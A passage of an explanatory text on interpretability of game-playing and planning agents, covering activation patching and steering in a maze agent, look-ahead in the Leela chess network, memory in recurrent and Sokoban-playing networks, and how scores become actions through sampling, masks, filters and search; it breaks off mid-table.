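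The choice of corrupted observation determines what the test can find. If the street without the dog is also darker, the makers may mistake a number that tracks brightness for one that tracks dogs. The replacement values come from a real observation, which is an advantage over blurring a picture, but mixing values from two runs may create a combination that no single observation would produce.

An experimenter can also write in values that did not come from any run. Setting an activation to zero is called ablation, and adding a multiple of a chosen direction, $h' = h+\alpha v$, is often called steering. Such edits can test stronger predictions. For example, if a number represents the dog's position, changing it should make the robot brake as if the dog were somewhere else. A successful edit shows that the value *can* control the action, but not that it does so in normal operation, because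 a large edit may override whatever usually determines the action.

### A maze agent with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) patched and edited the activations of an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. Other researchers had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five square region in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

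Before looking inside the network, Mini and colleagues checked whether the layout of the maze predicts the choice. They collected about 5,200 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing that the agent will reach the cheese is right 71.4 percent of the time. They then fitted a formula of the same kind as the probe's to three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The formula was right 82.4 percent of the time, and it gave the agent a lower chance of reaching the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. These distances therefore help predict the choice, but they leave more than a sixth of the outcomes unexplained.

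The formula's accuracy depends most on the distance from the cheese to the corner, falling to 75.9 percent without it. Mini and colleagues also highlighted the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This distance should not matter to an agent that only has to count steps, so they concluded that visibly close cheese activates the goal of reaching it. The evidence for this is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When they fitted the formula to 13 networks that differed in the size of the region where the cheese had been during training, the weight on this distance was zero in three of them and had the opposite sign in another.

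### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They tested these channels by patching in values from other mazes. If the 11 channels affect the action only through the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the action.

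In 200 mazes, patching the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels affect the action through the cheese's position, but the 11 percent means that they also carry something else that affects it. The 40 percent counts any change of action, whether or not the new action leads towards where the cheese was in the other maze.

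A second test, on 30 mazes, gave a less clear result. This time the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in each maze.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a different place. But about 70 percent of that effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so by this measure most of their effect doesn't depend on the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues called the result somewhat weaker than expected and pointed out that an average can hide a few large changes at important squares.

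Researchers changed one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, setting an activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The agent often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. The change did not work everywhere, and it worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner.

To measure this control, they took the cheese out of the maze, chose a target square, and computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it:

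$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. If every step had these probabilities, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3 percent of the time with channel 55 edited and 2.6 percent of the time with all 11 edited, about twice as often.

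Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that the network has other ways of finding cheese that they had not identified. They are probably right, but the edits themselves may explain part of the gap, since values set by hand may not closely match those that real cheese produces in the same 11 channels.

They also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it instead had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the corner more attractive to the agent, but subtracting it did not make the corner less attractive. If these vectors measured how strongly the agent pursues each goal,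 both adding and subtracting them should change its behavior. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view, which would explain why subtracting it works and adding it doesn't. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector did not cancel out when combined, so the network seems to process the two goals at least partly separately, and no single aim accounts for everything the agent does.

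### Looking ahead in chess

A maze agent can get by knowing where the cheese is, but good chess seems to require more, because the value of a move often depends on what it makes possible later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a network can consider its own later moves within a single forward pass or only recognises patterns on the current board.

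The researchers studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations. They used only the network, which is a transformer, the type also used in language models. The network keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and in each of its 15 layers, components called attention heads move information between squares. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much information every square receives from every other. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

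The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line of play, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

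To isolate what Leela computes beyond simple rules of thumb, the researchers made a corrupted version of each puzzle with a small change, such as an extra piece, that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

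In later layers, the first move's landing square mattered most, so information had apparently moved there from the third move's square. Jenner and colleagues found a head in layer 12, L12H12, that seems to move it. When they set to zero the single weight by which the head passes information from the third move's square to the first move's, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10 percent of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is remarkable given that the network has about 1.5 million attention weights, but in most puzzles the network depended on it much less.

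Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's jump apart. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece making that move. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

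Finally, they fitted a probe that predicts where the third move will land, given where the first one lands. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. This result alone would be weak evidence, since the network might not use the information the probe reads. Together with the patching results, it is good evidence that the network represents a later move and that this representation influences the first move.

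The evidence for look-ahead comes only from hard puzzles that Leela solved. In 83 percent of these, compared with 47 percent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not work out the exact procedure it uses.

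### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could decode the seventh move's landing square only weakly, though better than in an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. Head L12H12 mattered most where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially if checkmate follows. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

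Probes could find the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) in the network's activations, but patching those moves' landing squares had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. Cruz leaves open whether the network ignores this information or uses it in a spread-out form that patching one square at a time can't detect.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line of play often made the network more likely to start the other line. This would be expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other, which the earlier study had not tested.

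These results don't settle whether the network plans or has learned very good patterns. A network could learn that a certain arrangement of pieces makes h4 important without working through the moves that lead there, and patching h4 would then give much the same result. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions that were not in the training data, or on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns would help less. Researchers have also found evidence of planning in recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

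### When the right move does not reach the output

Even if Leela does look ahead, it often doesn't play the move it finds, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the network's output stage, a technique known as the logit lens, to get move probabilities for every layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first in some middle or late layer but not in the final output.

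They then repeated the earlier tests on these failures. A probe could still decode the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Cutting the same single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases. The look-ahead apparently still worked, but the network chose the wrong move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one.

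Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They computed the direction in its activations that makes it favour moves reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, a much larger gain than random directions produced. At the best setting, the network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 it had solved before.

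The experiment supports their explanation but does not isolate the mechanism. With the same edit, the network solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that it had not solved at *any* layer, so the edit does more than recover suppressed answers. It seems to make the network play more boldly, which helps because many puzzles call for a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues say they have not described how the network implements the preference. The last layer also makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different depths, the full network had a rating of 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670.

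Someone who traced the look-ahead and assumed it caused Leela's choices would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. To explain a choice, a trace therefore has to include whatever competes with the part it describes.

### How complete the accounts are

Redundancy is one obstacle to a complete account. When two activations carry the same information, as the van and the warning light did, patching either one alone changes nothing. Testing every combination would solve this, but the 128 channels at one layer of the maze network have about $3\times10^{38}$ combinations.

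The other obstacle is that networks spread each fact across many activations and use each activation for several purposes. Patching an activation therefore tends to change several things at once, as it did with the 11 cheese channels.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the most ambitious attempt so far to deal with both problems in a game-playing network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained a substitute for each attention and non-attention part of a newer Leela network. Each substitute imitates the original part's output using 16,384 "features", of which only 30 are active on any one square. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the situations were in which a feature was active. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and ordinary neurons 2.05. Simple features, such as one active only on the opponent's knights,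 were easy to verify. Labels for tactical ideas fitted less well. For a feature labelled "losing a rook or queen to a check", 71.5 percent of activations matched the label, but the feature was active in only 11.6 percent of the cases that matched, probably because the label is broader than what the feature responds to.

The substitutes are approximations, and the worst of them may miss up to 40 percent of the variation in the outputs they imitate. With 15 layers, two substitutes per layer and 64 squares, a single position has 57,600 active features and about 1.7 billion pairs of them to trace. So Lin and colleagues keep only the features whose removal most changes the probability of a given move, and measure how these affect one another.

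In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. Three features in different layers pass on the information that White's bishop protects the queen on h7. The checkmate depends on that protection, so these features should matter a great deal. But when Lin and colleagues cut the link from the bishop in all three, the probability of the queen move fell only to 23.4 percent. They attribute such small effects to similar features in other layers. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered the probability to 0.7 percent, but this reverses the features instead of removing them, so it is weak evidence of how much the network normally relies on them.

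White also has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate. Removing it from the board raises the probability of the winning move to 91.7 percent. Removing a first-layer feature that detects White's own pawns from that square instead raises the probability to 90.6 percent. A first-layer feature is so close to the input that deleting it is almost the same as deleting the pawn, so the close match is less impressive than it seems.

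How the network gets from the pawn to the move is harder to establish. Lin and colleagues traced part of the effect to a later feature concerned with exchanging queens, and argued that the network gives too much weight to defence. But changing that later feature directly raised the probability of the checkmate by less than four percentage points, whereas removing the pawn feature had raised it by about 62. Their explanation may be correct for part of the effect, but most of how the pawn influences the move is still unknown.

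Tracing one move also reveals little about the alternatives. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most likely moves in a position overlapped by about 7 percent on average. To explain why Leela preferred one move to another, an investigator would have to trace both.

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what networks can do and what people understand about how they work may widen as networks grow. The chess and maze networks are small by current standards, and they work in settings where the rules are known and researchers can set up any position. Even so, researchers have identified only some of the parts that influence the action, mostly in selected situations, and none of these studies describes a network well enough for someone to work out what it will do in a new position.

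## How past observations are carried in memory

The maze and chess networks compute each action from the current observation alone. An agent with memory can act differently on two identical observations, and the observation then can't explain the difference. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, trained an agent on a small task that requires memory. The agent walks from a starting square to a fork, where one branch leads to a reward and the other to a penalty. The reward and penalty swap places at random between attempts, and only the starting square shows which branch has the reward. The observation at the fork is the same in both cases, so the agent's choice there has to come from its internal state, and agents without memory did no better than chance.

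This agent's memory has only two possible values, so it is easy to interpret. Nishimori and colleagues ran the agent 10,000 times and graphed each combination of observation and memory value that occurred, along with the action the agent took. The memory distinguished the two reward positions until the agent reached the fork, where it turned accordingly. Since the policy has no other inputs, the graph fully explains the turn. Swapping the memory value at the fork would send the agent the other way. The graph also showed that the agent wasted a step at the start when the reward was on the right.

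Most agents with memory store far more numbers, and each can take any value in a range, so nobody can draw such a graph for them directly. A recurrent network carries the past in numbers that it updates at every step. Agents can also leave traces of the past in their surroundings, and language models can reread it as text.

### How a recurrent network updates its memory

In a common type of recurrent network, the long short-term memory or LSTM, each stored number $c_t$ changes by the rule

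$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + j_t\,i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

Here $i_t$ is a new value the network could store, and $j_t$ sets how much of it the network adds. The forget gate $f_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. The output gate $o_t$ scales what the rest of the network receives. The network computes all four from the current observation and $h_{t-1}$, so the internal state passed from step to step consists of both $c$ and $h$.

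Suppose the delivery robot runs at ten time steps a second and stores a number that becomes 0.9 when a dog is in view. Once the dog is behind the van, $j_t$ is 0 and the number is multiplied by $f_t$ at every step. If $f_t$ is 0.95, the number is still 0.32 after two seconds, which may be enough to make the robot brake. With an $f_t$ of 0.8, it falls to 0.01 in the same time, and almost no memory of the dog remains.

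Because the gates depend on what the robot sees, a later observation can prolong or erase the trace of an earlier one. Anyone explaining a high value in the memory therefore has to trace back through the gates to find when the network wrote it and what has kept it there. Activation patching still works, but replacing a value also changes later internal states. Replacing the whole memory just before the robot brakes would measure the effect of everything stored there, including the trace of the dog.

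### Displaying memory over time

An early approach was to show the memory to experts and let them look for patterns. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built a tool for this, *DRLViz*, and tried it on an agent in a version of the video game Doom. The agent has to collect four items in a fixed order and sees only what is in front of it. The tool draws the agent's 128 memory values as rows of a heat map, with one column for each step, next to a replay of what the agent saw and did.

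One of three researchers who explored the data noticed a number that was negative until a green armour came into view and positive from then on. The researcher first thought it showed that the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, the number stayed near zero while no armour was in view. The researcher then decided that it showed both whether the agent had seen any armour and whether it had collected the green one.

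As Jaunet and colleagues acknowledge, the tool can suggest such interpretations but cannot confirm them. It doesn't let users change a stored number and see whether the agent acts differently. Another of the researchers saw the agent enter the same dead end twice and concluded that the dead end was not in its memory, but it might have been there without affecting the agent's action.

The tool can also sort the rows by activity, on the assumption that active numbers matter more. In an easier Doom task, Jaunet and colleagues kept only the more active half of a 512-number memory, and the agent survived an average of 494 steps instead of 504. Without the result for a randomly chosen half, it is unclear whether the sorting found the important numbers or the memory was larger than the task required.

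### Turning memory into a finite-state machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, tried to convert an agent's continuous memory into one with a limited number of values. They trained a small network to compress the memory into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s and then reconstruct the memory from it. A second network did the same for the features the agent extracts from its observation. They inserted both networks into the trained agent, so that its memory and observation features both had to pass through the codes.

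Each memory code that occurred in play became a state in a finite-state machine, which has an action for every state and a table that gives the next state for each observation. A standard algorithm then merged states with equivalent behaviour. The method recovered the correct machine in artificial tasks where Koul and colleagues knew it in advance. For Pong, it produced a machine that played perfectly with 3 memory states and 10 kinds of observation.

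Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) re-examined such machines in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. In the merged Pong machine, the current observation was enough to determine the action, which suggested that the agent didn't need its memory. But merging ignores meaning, and it had put frames that look quite different to a person in the same state. Danesh and colleagues therefore left the states unmerged and searched for decision points, the states where what happens next depends on the observation. One of their Pong machines had 384 states and only two decision points.

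They then kept only one branch at every decision point, which left a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen. This sequence still won at Pong with the maximum of 21 points. The same was true in all seven Atari games they tried, including Space Invaders, where one machine had started with 102 decision points.

The two analyses thus describe different Pong players, one that needs only the screen and one that never uses it, and either approach is sufficient to win. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same screens, and an agent could choose its next action equally well by looking at the screen or by tracking how far the game had progressed. An unchanged score is therefore not enough to determine which approach the original network used. In Boxing, one machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it was little more than a record of a single game.

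Danesh and colleagues found decision points that made sense in control tasks such as balancing a pole, but the machines grow quickly in less predictable tasks. For an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points. Merging reduced the agent's machine from 1,426 states to 41, but the agent's score fell from 180 to 165.

### A network that plays Sokoban

Finite-state machines describe what a recurrent agent does but don't explain how its network computes what it stores. Two studies examine this computation in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent can use memory to continue an unfinished calculation, but it doesn't need memory to recall things that are out of sight, as the robot does with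 the dog, because the whole board is always visible and nothing happens at random.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) study two separately trained networks of the same design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network updates these numbers by the LSTM rule, but the gates at each square depend mainly on the three-by-three patch of squares around it. The network runs through its three layers three times at each step of the game. A small final network then turns the last layer's memory into probabilities for moving up, down, left and right.

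Both networks learned from reward alone. Nobody gave them a procedure for searching through possible moves or a model of what a push does.

### Future moves in the memory

Bush and colleagues used probes to test whether the memory contains the agent's future moves. For each square, one probe predicted which side the agent would next step onto it from, and another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square.

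These probes did far better than probes given the contents of the square on the board. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the network apparently stores each part of its plan at the square where it will happen. However, the board probes are easy to beat, because a simple classifier given one square, or a patch of nine, cannot work out a route, and almost any useful processing by the network would make the task easier.

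Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The board didn't change, but the probes became better at predicting what the agent would do later, so the network was evidently still revising its memory. Early in training, the versions of the network whose future moves the probes could predict best also solved the most additional puzzles when given time to stand still.

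When the researchers drew the decoded moves as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew from both ends over successive passes. In some puzzles the network first laid out a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

### Writing a different plan into memory

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route. In one set the agent chose its own route to the boxes, and in the other it chose a route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route.

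The researchers edited the agent's memory using the probes' own weights. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for every possible answer, and adding the list for "never" to a square's memory makes the probe classify that square as unused. They added this list at every step to squares on the short route, and added the list for the appropriate direction where the long route began. As a baseline, they added random lists of similar size. The table gives the share of 200 puzzles in each set that the agent solved by the long route, averaged over five probes.

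| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every case, and in the third layer they redirected boxes about twenty times as often as the random ones. This is strong evidence that the memory of future pushes guides the agent. The other baselines are surprisingly high. For the agent's route, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked quite often. Disturbing the memory along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, regardless of what the disturbance represents. The rates in the table also combine the two edits, so they do not separate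 the effect of blocking one route from the effect of proposing the other.

### Channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without probes. They looked at all 96 channels of their network and saw that many, which they call path channels, stand for a direction. If a channel for pushing right has a high value at some square, the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square.

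To check the labels, they edited channels during 10,000 moves and counted how often the agent took a different action that they had chosen.

| What the channels represent | Number of channels | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Path of a box | 20 | 86.3% |
| Path of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Paths in several directions | 29 | |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, at every square | 4 | 99.7% |
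| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | |
| No label | 21 | |

The two highest scores are the least informative, because those channels come just before the output and changing them is close to choosing the action directly. The channels for the agent's path score low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was. Edits based on probes reached 82.5 percent for boxes and only 20.7 percent for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes relying on channels that vary with the plan but don't affect the action.

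Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to the short-term channel once the first push is done.

In another test, the researchers erased what certain channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute their values from the current board and the remaining channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 percent, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference. The agent still solved some puzzles without the remembered plan, presumably because it can plan easier ones from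 scratch within a single step.

The forget gate mattered little. When the researchers replaced its values with their average at the start of each step, performance fell by less than 3 percent. Doing the same to the stored numbers $c$ reduced it by 21 percent, and doing it to $h$ left the network unable to solve any puzzle. So this network rebuilds its plan on each pass from the $h$ of the previous pass, whereas the robot in the example keeps its memory of the dog as a number that slowly fades.

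### How the network builds and corrects a plan

Since each channel has a meaning, the weights between channels can also be interpreted. These weights form kernels, three-by-three grids that set how strongly a square's neighbours affect it.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5, so the agent has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network proceeds as follows:

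1. Kernels that respond to the picture activate the "push right" channel next to familiar objects, here at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, just before the target.
2. A forward kernel activates the square to the right of each active square, and a backward kernel activates the one to the left. This adds squares 2 and 3 and completes the path.
3. The same kernels would also extend the path past the target and behind the box. Negative inputs from the picture and from channels that mark targets prevent this.

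The forward kernel shifts activity in the direction a push moves the box, so the kernels contain part of the game's transition dynamics. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channels to another's, which allows a path to turn. These turning kernels are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight ahead.

The kernels also let the network abandon a bad path. In a 20-by-20 puzzle, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned and ran into a wall. Walls produce negative values, and the kernels carried these back along the path just as they carry positive ones. Activity at the junction weakened until the other branch, which led to the box, took over. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

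They repeated this test in 512 puzzles, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels but in only 48.9 percent in the short-term ones, so about half of the sudden changes in short-term plans must have some other cause. One possible cause is that short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so that only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed the weights behind this suppression in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

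The account also led to a prediction about why the agent prefers short routes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network settles on whichever route connects first, and short routes usually do. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so the network might instead have learned to compare route lengths. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The test used a single puzzle, but the result would be hard to explain if the network measured length. An observer who saw only the agent's moves in ordinary puzzles could not tell the two explanations apart.

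Another prediction concerned failures on long paths, where activity fades as the path gets longer. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards and failed on winding puzzles larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve winding puzzles up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic.

### From the plan to the next action

The network turns a plan for the boxes into moves for the agent by copying each box's path into the agent's channels. It shifts the path by one square, since the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. To push a box down, for example, the agent must move down from the square above it. The agent's channels also extend their own paths, which connect the agent to the box it will push.

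These channels contain the whole route, but the network needs only the next move. Four other channels, one for each direction, isolate that move by combining the agent's planned path with a signal that marks the agent's position. Planned moves in one direction also suppress the channels for the other directions. As a result, the channel for the next move becomes strongly active at the agent's square during the second of the three passes.

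The network then takes the highest value in each of these four channels and spreads it across a whole grid in four more channels. The final network reads the action from these new channels, so it does not have to locate the agent. After the move, the new picture shows the agent or box in a different place. This change sends a negative input to the path channels, which deletes the step just taken.

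### How much of the network this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Erasing the memory of these channels together with 16 others had only a modest effect, so they are probably not central to planning. The labels for the remaining channels are approximate. To check them, the researchers predicted each channel's values from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.66 for the channels that hold a box's path, which means the predictions explained about 44 percent of the variation. It was 0.48 for channels that combine several directions, not much higher than the 0.40 for unlabeled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple prediction leaves out rejected plans and gradual changes in strength.

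The account also does not explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back. Moving its starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

Four more networks of the same design, trained separately, gave similar results. An automatic version of the labelling found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the first network, and all four had similar kernels for extending paths. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of this design that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture.

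Still, Sokoban suits this design unusually well. Every number in the memory belongs to a particular square, a plan is a path across those squares, and each move covers one square, the same distance a kernel reaches. A researcher can therefore overlay a channel on the board and see what it represents. The delivery robot's camera picture shifts whenever the robot turns, so a number in its memory would have no fixed place on the street, and a plan to wait for a dog to reappear would not be a path.

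## How scores become an action

The networks described so far all output a score for each possible action. Further code then uses these scores to select a single action, which isn't always the one with the highest score. Someone who has traced how the scores were produced may therefore still be unable to explain what the agent did.

### A random draw or the maximum

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a lamp post in the middle of the pavement. Its network gives a score of 2.0 to passing on the left, 1.9 to passing on the right and −1.0 to braking. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. A robot that draws its action from these probabilities takes the second-best action nearly half the time. The scores explain why it seldom brakes, but not why it went right on a particular morning. They slightly favoured the left, and the random draw happened to select the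 right.

Operators can often adjust how much chance matters by setting a temperature $T$, by which the software divides every score before the softmax. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, show how a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest score and a high one spreads it out. For the lamp post, the effect on the three actions is uneven:

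| Temperature | Left | Right | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.000 |

Lowering the temperature soon rules out the poor action, but the near tie remains a matter of chance for much longer.

Other agents take the action with the highest score. The robot would then always pass on the left, although a change of little more than 0.1 in one score would send it to the right. Hydari and Iqbal point out that scores can vary slightly on shared servers, for instance with the other requests the server is handling at the same time. When the top two scores are nearly tied, the agent's choice can therefore vary even without a random draw.

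A third rule, common in training, is epsilon-greedy. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes it as taking the best-scoring action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picking any action at random. With three actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the random picks alone make the robot brake about 3.3 percent of the time, however low the score for braking, and the network can't explain those stops.

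### Masks, filters and search

When an action is impossible or forbidden, a mask removes it before the choice by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If road works close the left side of the pavement, the mask removes passing on the left, and the robot passes on the right with probability 0.95 or brakes with probability 0.05. The network still gives passing on the left the highest score, so a saliency map for the top-scoring action would explain a move the robot couldn't make. If the same mask was active throughout training, training never corrected the scores of the forbidden actions, so they may mean very little.

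A safety filter acts after the agent has chosen. It might compute whether the robot can stop before the next obstacle and, if not, replace the chosen action with braking. Agents built on language models have more such steps between output and action. Hydari and Iqbal list validity checks, retries, fallbacks, time limits and rules for reading the model's output, any of which can change what the agent does. An investigator can test whether a filter affected the action in a given case by repeating the decision with the same random numbers and the filter switched off.

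Search changes the choice more thoroughly. AlphaZero's network supplies a probability $P(a)$ for each move and an estimate of how good a position is. Before moving, the program explores many possible continuations. At each position along the way it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $N(a)$ is how often it has already tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves, $Q(a)$ is the average estimate of the positions the move led to, and $c$ is a constant. In serious play it then makes the move it tried most often. A move that the network considers unlikely gets few tries at first, but good results raise $Q(a)$ and attract more. The studies of Leela's look-ahead used its network without the search, so they explain which move the network prefers, and the full program may play another.

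### Storing the draw and replaying it

Chance is easier to include in an explanation if the software keeps it apart from the scores. The Gumbel-Max method does this by adding a random amount of noise $g_i$ to every score and taking the largest sum:

$$a = \arg\max_i\,(z_i+g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i).$$

Each $u_i$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. According to *A* Sampling* (2014), this selects each action with exactly its softmax probability. For example, with two actions, the difference between the two noise values exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{x})$, so the first action is chosen with probability $1/(1+e^{z_2-z_1})$, which equals $e^{z_1}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})$. *FlashSampling* (2026) notes that the program never has to compute the softmax, since it only needs the largest sum. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) adds that the method also works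 on a subset of the options, so it works with masks.

At the lamp post, one draw might look like this:

| | Left | Right | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
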